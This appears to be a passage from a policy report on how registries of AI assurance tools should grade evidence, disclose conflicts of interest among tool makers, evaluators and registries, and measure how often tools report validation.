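Many tools have one study or none. Reviewers can still apply GRADE to a single study, and a registry can record that a tool has none. More studies would not necessarily settle how far the evidence supports a tool's claims. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection* (Jodalli, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 reviews covering 341 studies of AI that detects oral cancer. It reported a pooled sensitivity of 90%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 99%, but also found "a critical deficit in implementation research", so the question of use in practice remained largely open despite hundreds of accuracy studies.

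GRADE favours randomised trials, which hardly exist for assurance tools, so every tool will get a poor rating for its effect on decisions. A registry should accept this, since a more generous scale would not make anyone better informed. The WHO panel gave useful advice without trials because it could explain why accuracy was a reasonable substitute. A toolmaker can try to do the same by showing that the faults its tool finds can be fixed and that users fix them.

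Software also changes faster than researchers can study it. Khalifa and colleagues note that grades need updating as new evidence appears, and suggest partly automating the search for it. Each grade should state the version tested and the date. When a new version is released, old results become more indirect but still have some value, and the size of the change depends on the claim. Developers can rerun tests of computation within minutes of a change. Chen and colleagues published their scripts, so others could repeat their experiments on the current toolkit, but the scripts use TensorFlow 1.15, a long-outdated version of a machine-learning library, and would need some repair. Evidence about decisions in organisations takes longest to collect, but it may also be less affected by small changes to the code.

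The most practical worry is that vendors will quote a grade out of context. GRASP is vulnerable to this because it produces a single code, and "A3" looks impressive to readers who don't know it can rest on an expert panel's opinion. A registry can reduce the risk by grading each claim separately and publishing the results as sentences. For AI Fairness 360, the listing could read: "The toolkit probably computes its metrics correctly. It may reduce measured disparity in tabular data; in an independent test of 17 methods, 15 of them from this toolkit, fairness improved in 46% of scenarios. Its effect on real decisions is very uncertain." IBM could still quote only the first sentence, but readers would see which claim it covered.

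## Conflicts of interest among tool makers, evaluators and registries

IBM wrote the code and tests for AI Fairness 360 and ran the first experiments with it. This gave IBM a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias those who make, test or list a tool. The conflict exists whether or not anyone at IBM favoured the toolkit, so recording it doesn't accuse anybody of misconduct.

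A conflict of interest doesn't have to be financial. Kaye and Dixon, who criticised methods they found in the OECD's Catalogue, both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts. They disclose this in their report, so readers can take it into account. Their membership would presumably have made them gentler towards the OECD, which if anything makes their criticism more credible.

### Four kinds of conflict

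| Conflict | Example | What the party could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A developer evaluates its own tool | Anthropic tested its own method for turning activations into text | Reputation or sales, if the tool does badly |
| An AI company supplies tools for judging its own systems | Amazon evaluated Nova Premier under its own safety framework | Approval of its systems, if the tool is strict |
| An auditor sells both the tool and the audit | Holistic AI sells governance software and audits | Past audits as well as future sales, if the software misses faults |
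| A registry depends on the organisations it lists | DSIT's Portfolio consists of case studies that organisations submit | Future submissions, if its appraisals are harsh |

A tool's developer benefits when the tool looks accurate, while an AI company benefits when its own systems pass. The company may therefore prefer a tool that is accurate about faults its systems don't have. Tests on planted faults would not reveal this if the company also chose which faults to plant.

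Governments often turn to AI companies for ways of measuring AI systems. Kaye gave examples in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. Singapore's AI Verify had at some point incorporated an IBM method for removing disparate impact, and a later Singaporean catalogue for generative AI mentioned scoring methods from OpenAI and Google. Kaye wants companies to take part, since they know how they built their systems, but objects to them "grading their own homework". Kaye considered Chile's public procurement process better because government agencies there tell vendors how they want fairness and explainability measured.

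An auditor that sells its own software has a particular reason to overlook the software's flaws. If it finds that the software misses some kind of bias, it has to tell earlier clients that their clean results may be wrong. An auditor using another company's software would also have to tell its clients, but could then switch products.

Registries depend on companies to submit tools. If DSIT or the OECD published severe appraisals, some companies might stop submitting them, and its registry would look emptier. This is a guess about incentives, since neither body publishes appraisals that someone could check for leniency.

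### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on how much conflicts of interest matter. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
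| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If half of the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The interval for harms is too wide to show a difference in either direction. Conclusions also agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A buyer who reads only the summary of a sponsored study is therefore more likely to be misled than one who reads the results.

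The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned and followed up patients about as soundly as other studies did, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. A registry that checks only whether a developer's test was well designed could therefore miss the problem.

Company-funded trials might report better results simply because companies fund trials of their most promising drugs. Oostrom (2024) tested this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by looking at trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs with the same alternatives but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Over the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its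 manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Oostrom attributes most of this gap to publication bias, because the gap shrank once the data included unpublished trials. Similar selection could easily happen with an assurance tool. Suppose a tool detects 70% of biased models, and its developer tests it four times, on 20 biased models each time, and publishes only the best result. On average, the published figure will be about 80%. All four tests could be flawless, so an appraiser who read only the published one would find nothing wrong with it.

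Other studies are less clear. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the rest. The gap was no longer significant when the researchers separated trials against another drug from trials against a placebo or nothing. Part of it may come from what companies choose to compare their drugs with, although only 37 trials had no industry funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry involvement and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials. But industry had funded 88% of those trials, and the researchers say they may have missed an association because the comparison group was small. Oostrom's result deserves more weight than either because that study holds both the drug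 and its competitor constant.

### Developers' studies in education

Educational programmes are more like assurance tools than pills are, because their results depend on how people use them. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on teaching programmes. They counted a study as the developer's if the developer had conducted or paid for it. Among studies of the same programme, the developers' studies reported average effects 1.7 times as large as the independent ones.

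An earlier draft gave similar figures. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes 96 independent studies and 73 linked to the developer. Effects were 70% larger in the developer-linked studies. For the 18 programmes with both kinds of study, the developers' results tended to be 80% larger.

In other fields too, studies have reported larger effects when the evaluators were involved in the programme. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* cites a review of criminology trials in which effects were more than twice as large when the programme's creators ran the trial. In *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, independent evaluators found significantly smaller effects than researchers who had helped design or deliver the programme.

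Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has to report to a government or foundation, while a company can decide not to release its study. According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf also found a developer's study that had excluded some students after randomly choosing them for the programme. If the excluded students were the ones who struggled, the programme would look better than it was.

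Developers also often write their own tests of what students have learned. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises an analysis of 645 studies that found effects roughly twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on other measures. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later examined 373 studies from the Clearinghouse (the number is from EdCentral) and also found larger effects on measures made by people with a possible stake in the programme than on independent ones. Differences in study quality, or in how faithfully schools had followed the programme, did not seem to explain this. The two kinds of measure overlapped only slightly in what they captured.

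This doesn't always mean that the developer's measure is bad, since it may test exactly what the programme teaches, while a national exam covers much else. Gilbert and Soland, in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, looked at individual test questions in 30 studies. Accounting for the questions' properties reduced the gap between developers' and independent measures from 0.24 to 0.15 standard deviations. The fairness toolkits have a similar weakness. A developer that writes both a method for reducing bias and the metric for judging it can show an improvement that an outsider's metric would not detect.

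A registry should treat these averages as a reason to look for an independent test and shouldn't use any of them as a correction factor. Dividing a claimed sensitivity of 90% by 1.7 gives 53%, but that result is meaningless because the ratio describes gains in test scores and may not hold for any particular developer.

### Evidence from AI

Croce and Hein's re-test of image classifiers is a close AI parallel because it compares developers' figures with an outsider's for the same models. The outside figure was almost always lower, but conflicts of interest do not explain all of the difference. Croce and Hein had a newer and stronger test, so even a developer with no stake in the result might have published a figure that was too high.

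Croce and Hein also had a conflict of interest, since every defence they broke made their attack look better. That conflict hardly matters, because anyone can confirm the failures they found. Conflicts matter more when outsiders can't easily check a result, for example when a company reports that its closed tool raised no false alarms on its clients' systems.

Many tools are hard to check in this way. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. Of all the tools, 22% were proprietary, compared with 30% of those for analysing a model's performance and 42% of explainability tools. The most popular performance tools came disproportionately from companies with more than 10,000 employees, so large companies build many of the tools that outsiders would use to examine large companies'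 systems. The catalogue ends in September 2023 and does not measure whether ownership affects the reported results.

### The case for developers' evidence

A registry that ignored everything developers say about their own tools would lose a lot of evidence, including IBM's tests of AI Fairness 360. For many smaller tools, the only evidence probably comes from their developers.

Developers also know how to run their tools. An outsider who had tested only ART's version of the attack in AttackBench would have wrongly blamed the attack for poor results caused by an unhelpful default setting. Evaluations of programmes for preventing social problems carry the same risk. *Ethical Challenges in Promoting the Implementation of Preventive Interventions* warns that a replication with poor training or delivery can produce confusing results and set the field back. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy,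 Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* says the larger effects in original teams' studies could equally reflect biased research or better delivery of the programme. Oostrom's finding is harder to explain by better delivery, because a pill contains the same molecule whoever pays for the trial.

Outsiders often lack access as well. In the interviews by Ojewale and colleagues, an auditor at a civil society group complained that those given access "are usually the people who are willing to say nice things". Auditors who collect data without permission risk retaliation. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising algorithm. Some platforms ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access. This lets the company choose its examiners, so outside evaluations that depend on such permission are less independent than they appear.

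These are good reasons to accept developers' evidence, but they support some kinds more than others. A test that anyone can rerun loses little credibility when it comes from the developer. An unfavourable result, such as the Anthropic interpretability team's warning about its own methods, is also fairly credible. Outside checks are most needed for favourable figures from data that nobody else can see.

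### Whether disclosure is enough

Declaring interests takes little effort, and it works for small projects that no outsider has time to test. Without it, buyers can't tell an independent test from a commissioned one. Toolmakers may argue that they should only have to make this declaration, since buyers can then discount the results as they see fit. But voluntary disclosure is patchy. The Hechinger Report says Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out whether a developer had funded a study, and a software buyer is unlikely to do that.

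Even when conflicts of interest are fully disclosed, the buyer has to guess how much to discount the results. If a vendor that tested its own tool reports 90% sensitivity, the true figure might be 88% or 60%. The buyer also can't tell from the vendor's name how many tests it ran and didn't publish. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before starting, addresses that problem directly. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after leading medical journals began to require preregistration in 2005, although other norms about openness were changing at the same time. A toolmaker could similarly publish the number of models, the alarm threshold and the planned metrics before running a test.

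Recusal means that a person with a stake takes no part in the decision. It works when a registry employee used to work for a vendor, since a colleague can appraise that vendor's tool. It doesn't help when the whole institution has a stake. Replacing one DSIT official with another would not make DSIT less dependent on submissions, so such a registry would need outside appraisers. Developers can't recuse themselves from their own tools, but they can let someone else choose the test systems and publish the result.

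Independent replication is the only one of these measures that produces new evidence about the tool. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* cites a review of psychology research in which 92% of findings replicated when the original team repeated the work, and 65% when an independent team did. Some of the independent teams may have made mistakes, so the true reliability of the findings could lie between the two figures.

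A joint test would deal with much of this disagreement. The developer would fix the version and settings in advance and train the testers, so it could not easily blame the settings if the tool did badly. The outside team would choose faulty and sound AI systems without showing them to the developer, run the tool and publish whatever it found. The developer could add a comment but not stop publication.

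Every listing should at least disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure should not raise the certainty assigned to the evidence. If IBM declared its interest in AI Fairness 360, for example, the tool's calculations would be no more likely to be right.

### What a listing should disclose

The reporting guideline for randomised trials is a useful model. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks trial reports to name every funder and describe its exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. In one of its examples, the funders had no role in any of these. In another, the drug company Merck helped to design the study, collect, analyse and interpret the data, and write the report. Both statements are complete, but they should affect a reader's confidence very differently, and a field for only the funder's name would not record the funder's role.

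The entries below are invented, and concern a tool for checking CV-screening models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool, and what do they sell? | Company A. It sells the tool and a CV-screening model |
| Who paid for its development? | Company A, and a public research grant |
| Who tested it, and what do they sell? | University B. It sells nothing related to the tool |
| Who paid for the test? | Company A |
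| What part did the funder play? | It chose the settings and trained the testers. It did not choose the test models and could not block publication |
| How many tests have the maker and testers run, and how many have they published? | Three run, two published. The third found many false alarms in small samples |
| Who submitted the listing, and what do they sell? | Consultancy C. It sells audits that use the tool |
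| Does the registry, or anyone who reviewed the listing, have a stake? | The registry receives no money from A, B or C. One reviewer used to work for A and did not review this entry |

The questions about what each party sells are the most important addition. The OECD's form asks how the submitter is related to the tool, and Consultancy C could truthfully answer that it is a user. A buyer would not learn from this that C earns money whenever a client chooses the tool. A buyer also would not learn from Company A's name alone that the tool may be used to judge A's own CV-screening model.

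The listing should also name funders that paid only part of the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of trials with mixed funding. Companies may share the cost of trials that are less likely to succeed, so the difference doesn't prove that outside money reduces bias. It does suggest that a single "industry funded" box would leave out useful information.

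Most makers could complete these fields in a few minutes, and a volunteer project could write "unpaid volunteers, no outside tests". The number of unpublished tests is the hardest entry to verify, since only the maker and its testers may know it. A registry could ask the maker to sign that entry and, for new tests, could check it against the published plans.

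## How often tools report validation, failure conditions and conflicts of interest

Before a registry asks for these disclosures, it would help to know how many tools already have them. Of the five surveys that come close to answering this, one gives a rate for validation, but none counts the tools with stated failure conditions or disclosed conflicts of interest.

| Survey | Sample | Validation | Failure conditions | Conflicts of interest |
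|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 226 responsible AI tools | 82 report some (36%) | No count | No count |
| Berman and colleagues | 37 publications on 27 tools | 4 directly discuss effectiveness | No count | No count |
| Kaye and Dixon | 18 tools from governments and international bodies | No count | No count, but 7 name a criticised measure | No count |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 390 audit tools | No count | No count | No count, but the type of owner is recorded |
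| Papademas and colleagues | 938 tools in the OECD Catalogue | No count | No count | No count |

"No count" means only that the researchers did not record the item. Some of these tools may well describe their limits or name their funders.

### The 36% figure

Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers on AI governance and took the top 100 results for each combination of search terms. This gave them 1,313 different papers, including five earlier reviews whose tools they also considered. After discarding papers on unrelated subjects, such as using AI to audit a company's accounts, and applying further criteria, they had 226 tools.

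Of the 226 tools, 82 (36.3%) reported some form of validation. The paper gives the number without validation as 151 (63.7%), but the two counts add up to 233. The correct number is probably 144, which fits both the total and the percentage. If 151 were correct, the validated share would be 33%, so the error makes little difference.

The broad definition of validation matters more, since it covers hypothetical case studies and tests of code as well as real pilots. For example, Model Cards, a template for describing a model's intended use and limitations, counted as validated because its makers had worked through two hypothetical cases. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research that found the template's emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms. They give examples of each kind of validation in their main text but don't say how many of the 82 tools had been through a real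 pilot. Their table of validated tools also, oddly, includes one of the five review articles.

The share of tools whose documentation contains the evidence a buyer would want is lower than 36%, perhaps much lower. The share with good evidence somewhere could be higher, because Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at what each tool's own documentation mentioned and ignored studies that outsiders published later. They argue that busy organisations are unlikely to search for evidence that the documentation leaves out. This is a sensible way to measure disclosure, but it groups tools whose documentation omits an excellent independent test with tools that nobody has ever tested.

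They also suggest that some experts who consulted the people concerned and invited feedback on their tools may have felt that a separate validation study was unnecessary, which would help explain why so many makers report none. Consultation can improve a tool, but it can't reveal how many biased models the tool misses.

### How reliable the coding was

Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset of the tools and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

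α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers report good agreement on the stage of AI development that a tool addresses (0.883) and on the people it is meant for (0.824). They labelled validation in the same exercise but give no score for it. Each then labelled a share of the remaining tools alone.

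Validation may have been harder to label than the other two, since a coder has to decide whether a worked example in a paper amounts to a case study. Suppose the coders missed one in ten of the tools that reported validation and wrongly credited one in ten of those that didn't. If the true share is *p*, then

0.363 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

and *p* is about 33%. If both error rates were one in five, it would be about 27%. These error rates are invented, but they show that ordinary coding mistakes could shift the result by more than the discrepancy between 144 and 151.

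### Which tools the figure covers

The 36% figure may not apply to a registry's own listings, because Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools that handle only one type of model or one method of explanation. That would rule out many of the technical entries in the OECD Catalogue. They also excluded tools meant for governments and tools for which they couldn't identify a user or a stage of development.

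Their tools came from a search for research papers, which often need some kind of evaluation to get published. A company that submits an 80-word description to the OECD does not have to include one, so registry listings may report evaluations less often, although nobody has checked.

Some of the other percentages in the study are easy to misread because they are shares of the validated tools, not validation rates. For example, 59.8% of the validated tools address statistical modelling, and 17.1% address the early question of whether an AI system is worth building at all. Calculating the validation rate for modelling tools would require dividing the number of validated modelling tools by the number of all modelling tools. Similarly, 9.8% of the validated tools are for communities affected by AI, which could reflect a lack of validation or a lack of such tools.

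### What evaluators tested

Berman and colleagues studied fewer tools in more detail. In late 2022 they found 243 tools and removed 98, including some that were no longer available or were only sets of principles. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 that covered a wide range of types, makers and stages of development, and read 37 publications about them. Companies made 15 of the 27, universities six, civil society groups three and mixed teams three.

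Because the tools were chosen for variety, the sample can't show what share of all tools has been evaluated, but it is better evidence of what evaluators do. Workshops were the most common activity (nine publications), followed by worked examples and follow-up surveys (seven each). Most evaluations focused on usability. None of the ten activities listed is a trial comparing AI systems built with a tool to those built without it.

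Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness, and only two of those report a study of it. These two describe the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third says that its guide has a societal impact because it is effective at helping people explore ethical questions. The fourth acknowledges that measures based on users capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

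Many evaluators described their tasks as realistic, but at least nine of the 37 publications used the Adult, COMPAS or German Credit datasets, which are probably tidier than an employer's files.

The count of four depends on judgement. One researcher picked out the relevant passages and discussed them with a second, and all three researchers settled the final themes together. They report no measure of agreement, which is normal for this kind of qualitative study. They also read only public documents in English, so they would have missed any unpublished trial that a company ran on its own staff. Some such trials probably exist, given how many of the tools came from industry, but buyers can't use unpublished results.

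### Government tools and three criticised measures

The best-known figure from Kaye and Dixon, "more than 38%", is close to the 36% above but measures something different. Kaye and Dixon reviewed over 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found that 18 fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They counted the tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME (earlier sections described the weaknesses of all three). They also counted any tool that named AI Fairness 360, Aequitas or BlackBoxAuditing, because parts of these draw on the four-fifths rule. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) met at least one of these conditions.

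The appendix to their report shows how differently the seven treat the measures.

| Tool | What it does with the measure |
|---|---|
| AI Verify, Singapore | Runs SHAP as part of its software |
| Data science handbook, Inter-American Development Bank | Covers Shapley values in a detailed workbook section |
| Veritas fairness method, Monetary Authority of Singapore | Refers to the four-fifths rule and names AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas as common tools |
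| Bidding terms for AI projects, Chile | Mentions that LIME could be used |
| Responsible AI paper, India | Mentions LIME and SHAP |
| Accountability framework, US Government Accountability Office | Names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider |
| Catalogue of tools, OECD | Lists 15 entries connected with the measures |

Only the first two clearly build in one of the measures or teach it at length. They make up 11% of the 18 tools, or 17% with the Veritas method included. Each tool accounts for almost six percentage points, so decisions about what to include greatly affect the result. Kaye and Dixon also noticed that some case studies in the UK's Portfolio mention SHAP, but the Portfolio is not one of the 18. Including it, as they did the OECD's Catalogue, would have made the result eight out of 19, or 42%.

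### Whether a mention is a fair test

Counting mentions is useful for measuring how widely official documents have spread these methods. When a government names a method in official guidance, some readers will take that as approval, whatever the text around it says. People can adopt a method with little encouragement, as the data scientist who borrowed AI Fairness 360's 80% threshold did.

Counting mentions of methods such as SHAP and the four-fifths rule is a poor test of whether a tool is sound, because it treats a warning like a recommendation. An earlier Veritas document suggests SHAP or LIME for explaining AI systems but cautions that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". A registry that published the failure conditions proposed for SHAP and the four-fifths rule would have to name both, so it would do worse on this test than a registry that never mentioned them.

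The test also misses questionable measurements that go by other names, including two that are not among the seven. A policy in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu proposes scoring AI systems on fairness, privacy and several other criteria but doesn't explain how to work out the scores. Dubai's government offers a questionnaire that turns a developer's own answers into scores for fairness, accountability and transparency, and nobody audits the answers.

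A better survey would record whether each document warns against a measure, names it, recommends it or incorporates it. It would also record the measure's intended purpose, because a search for the word "SHAP" doesn't distinguish using it for debugging from using it to advise loan applicants.

Kaye and Dixon's findings say that at least 12 entries in the OECD Catalogue feature the criticised measures, but their appendix lists 15. SHAP and LIME each appear twice on that list, apparently because the OECD had duplicate entries. Two others, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate how much each training example is worth to a model and don't explain individual predictions. Without the two duplicates and these two methods, 11 would remain. Dividing any of these counts by 938, the size of the Catalogue in July 2025, would give a misleading share because the list dates from 2023.

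The 38% figure also does not measure how many tools lack validation. Kaye and Dixon did not set out to check whether each tool had been through a quality assessment. They noticed that some providers had carried one out and others had not, but they give no numbers for either group.

### Following the tools into use

Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, moved from studying what such tools contain to studying how people apply them in Canada, Chile and Singapore. The World Privacy Forum's *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile* describes the same change of approach, which includes looking for room for improvement.

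Observing three countries can't provide a rate, but it can answer questions that a survey of documents can't. Chile's bidding terms say that LIME could be used. An observer could find out whether any supplier has used it, what the agency did with the explanation, and whether anyone checked that it was right. If no supplier ever ran LIME, counting Chile among the seven would exaggerate the problem. Canada is a useful comparison because its algorithmic impact questionnaire also produces a score, but it is not among the seven. An observer could check whether officials treat that score as a reason to investigate or as permission to go ahead.

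### What the two largest surveys recorded

Ojewale and colleagues collected 148 audit tools from existing lists, news articles and other sources, then added 181 through further searches and 61 more by September 2023. One researcher labelled each tool by its licence, the type of organisation behind it, the AI systems it covers, its intended users and its format, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. The labels don't show whether anyone has tested the tools.

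About a fifth of the collection (75 of 390) is statements of principles and similar documents. It isn't clear what it would mean to validate a statement of principles, so a validation rate for the whole collection would be hard to interpret. Some of the paper's totals are also inconsistent. For example, the number of tools for analysing performance is 126 in a table and 116 in the text.

The interviews are more relevant to the question, because several of the 35 practitioners doubted the methods behind popular tools. One auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods". The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that experienced auditors have these doubts but not how common they are.

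Papademas and colleagues analysed every tool in the OECD Catalogue, so their totals have no sampling error. But they could count only what the OECD records, which is each tool's objectives and type and, for the 24 trust and quality marks, the stage of development, target users, required skills and expected benefits. The OECD's form has no fields for validation evidence, failure conditions or funding, so they could not count how many tools report these.

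### The nearest evidence on failure conditions and conflicts

Some of the publications that Berman and colleagues read acknowledge limitations of the study, such as a small number of participants. A limitation like "We interviewed only eight people" is a reason for a buyer to be cautious about the findings. To know when not to use the tool, the buyer needs a failure condition, such as "the metric is unreliable with fewer than 50 applicants per group". A survey that put both under "limitations" would overstate how often makers disclose failure conditions.

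The descriptions of the 37 publications allow a rough count of conflicts of interest. In three, the tool's developers report on their own experience of using it. In four, the evaluators recruited participants only from the large technology company where they themselves worked. Six describe repeated cycles of development and evaluation, which suggests close ties between the people building the tool and the people judging it. Because some publications belong to more than one group, the total is ten of the 37.

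That count is a minimum, because Berman and colleagues were not looking for conflicts and mention these details for other reasons. It also isn't a disclosure rate, because it includes developers who write openly about using their own tool and would miss an evaluator with a hidden consulting contract. Testing a tool repeatedly during development is good engineering, and is a problem for a buyer only when the tool has had no other tests.

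Ojewale and colleagues matched 187 of the 312 organisations in their collection to Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding. These organisations account for 247 of the 390 tools, so researchers could look up something about the maker of roughly 63% of the tools, even if the documentation gave no information about it. Crunchbase would not show who paid for a particular test.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

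The three surveys that have a numerator cannot be meaningfully combined, because they count different things. The first counts tools that report some validation (82 of 226), the second counts publications that discuss effectiveness (4 of 37), and the third counts tools that name a measure with known problems (7 of 18). A high value would be good in the first two cases and bad in the third, so the pooled figure of 93 out of 281, or 33%, has no meaning.

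The samples also overlap. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed the tools in the collection by Ojewale and colleagues, so many tools probably appear in both. AI Fairness 360 does, and Kaye and Dixon mark down any tool that names it, so pooling the samples would treat it as both a success and a failure.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for differences between surveys, but only if the surveys cover roughly the same question and it is clear how each sample was selected. Here one team searched the research literature, another chose tools for variety and a third selected official documents. None of the samples is random, so a confidence interval around any of the percentages would include only random sampling error and leave out the larger error from how the researchers found their tools. The surveys are also getting old, and even the most recent data, from the OECD Catalogue in July 2025, exclude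 tools added since.

### The missing study

Researchers could audit registry listings directly without much difficulty. They would list all the entries on a fixed date and save a copy of each, since makers can edit them. They would remove duplicates, such as the second listing for ART, and entries that are not assurance tools, such as Amazon's water-monitoring program. Then they would draw 200 of the remaining entries at random. If they expected to find more unsuitable entries later, they could draw 250 and use the first 200 that qualified.

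Two people would code every listing independently, using definitions fixed in advance. The examples here are invented.

| Disclosure | Would count | Would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Flagged 80 of 100 models with a planted bias" | "Rigorously tested by experts" |
| Failure condition | "Often raises false alarms with fewer than 50 applicants per group" | "Users need some statistical training" |
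| Conflict of interest | "We sell this tool and paid for the test", or "We have no financial interest in this tool" | The maker's name or logo alone |

The coders should also record whether the evidence of validation is a hypothetical example, a test of the code, a test on known cases, a usability study or a study of the tool's effects in practice. Readers who consider hypothetical examples worthless could then leave them out and recalculate the rate, which they can't do with the figure of 82.

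The coders would answer each question three times, first from the listing alone, then from the documentation it links to, and finally after a search for outside studies. Their answers for AI Fairness 360 would probably change quite a bit at each step. Its OECD listing describes what the toolkit contains, IBM's paper describes tests, and the best evidence on its bias-reduction methods comes from researchers in London. If many tools followed this pattern, a registry could improve its listings considerably just by adding links to existing studies. If the third step added little to the first, the registry would have to ask for new tests.

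The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of listings:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 36% of 200 sampled listings reported validation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 43%, a margin of 6.7 percentage points. For a registry of around 900 tools, the margin would shrink to about 6 points because the sample would include more than a fifth of all entries. That is precise enough to show whether most listings report validation. If none of the 200 listings disclosed a conflict of interest, the rule of three would put the true disclosure rate below about 1.5%.

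Comparing types of tool would require a larger sample. If only 50 of the 200 listings were fairness tools, their margin of error would be about 13 points, and a ten-point difference between fairness and robustness tools could easily be due to chance. To get within 7 points for each of the three types covered in this report, the researchers would need almost 200 listings of each, and some registries may not have that many.

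Researchers who code the listings should publish their agreement separately for validation, failure conditions and conflicts of interest. If 36% of listings report validation, an alpha of 0.8 means the coders disagree on about 9% of listings, or 18 of 200. A third person could settle those cases, and the original codes should stay public so that others can see where the definitions were unclear. None of the coders should make or sell assurance tools or work for the registry.

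At half an hour per listing, two coders would need about 200 hours in total for the first two steps. The search for outside studies would take longer. Registry staff who are unsure about the definitions could first test them on the UK Portfolio's 75 case studies. These have a heading for limitations, and coding the text under it would soon show whether coders can tell a failure condition from a practical difficulty.

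## What a registry can do with an appraisal

Suppose a registry's appraisers find that a fairness tool has passed one decent test, run by its maker, and that nobody has studied whether the tool improves decisions. The registry could leave the listing alone, publish the facts without comment, add a grade or remove the tool. US health and education agencies have for decades run registries that grade evidence, and their experience helps show what each choice involves.

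### Four policies

The OECD and the UK government currently list tools with a disclaimer. This costs little, new tools can be listed quickly, and officials never have to defend a judgement about a company's product. It works well for specialists, who can evaluate a metric themselves once they know it exists. The main drawback is that other readers may take the listing as a sign of quality, and vendors have encouraged them to.

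A registry could instead require disclosure but give no grade. It would reject an incomplete form but accept "no tests" as an answer. At best, makers would carry out most of the work, buyers could compare the answers, and a public "no tests" would give makers a reason to test their tools. But buyers would still have to interpret the answers, and many would not realise that a test on 20 models is weak evidence.

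Publishing a grade helps buyers who have only an afternoon to choose a tool and no training in statistics. The main cost is skilled labour, which the registry has to pay for again whenever a tool changes substantially. A careless grade can do more harm than a disclaimer because people are more likely to rely on it.

The strictest policy is to refuse or remove tools that fall below a threshold. A listing would then mean roughly what many readers already assume it means. This would matter most if a government allowed its departments to buy only listed tools. The main drawback is that a company already using a removed tool might never learn what was wrong with it, and other buyers couldn't tell a tool that had failed a test from one that nobody had tested.

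### Medical guidelines

The National Guideline Clearinghouse opened in 1997. Its NEATS ratings covered funding, conflicts of interest and the use of evidence. The clearinghouse closed in July 2018 because the agency that ran it did not receive funding to continue, according to Sender (2019) in *ECRI Institute Guidelines Trust*. The ECRI Institute, its main contractor, then built a replacement called the ECRI Guidelines Trust.

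The Trust checks whether a guideline qualifies, then grades those that do on a scorecard based on NEATS. To qualify, a guideline must be in English, be no more than five years old, and come from a medical society or similar organisation. It must also make recommendations about patient care and be based on a systematic review, with details of the search, study selection and analysis.

The threshold concerns how a guideline's developers worked, so a guideline can qualify even if its systematic review found only weak evidence. A registry of AI tools could similarly require a documented test without requiring a good result. It would need a time limit shorter than five years, since a tool's developers may release several versions in one year.

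Guidelines that meet only some of the criteria may still get a link to the full text, without a scorecard. Sender, a university librarian, found that users then had to go back to the criteria to work out how much to trust the guideline. An AI registry could avoid this by stating why a grade is missing, such as "not yet appraised" or "no documented test".

The Trust also asks a guideline's developer to approve its inclusion. That would be a mistake for assurance tools, because a maker who expected a poor grade could refuse.

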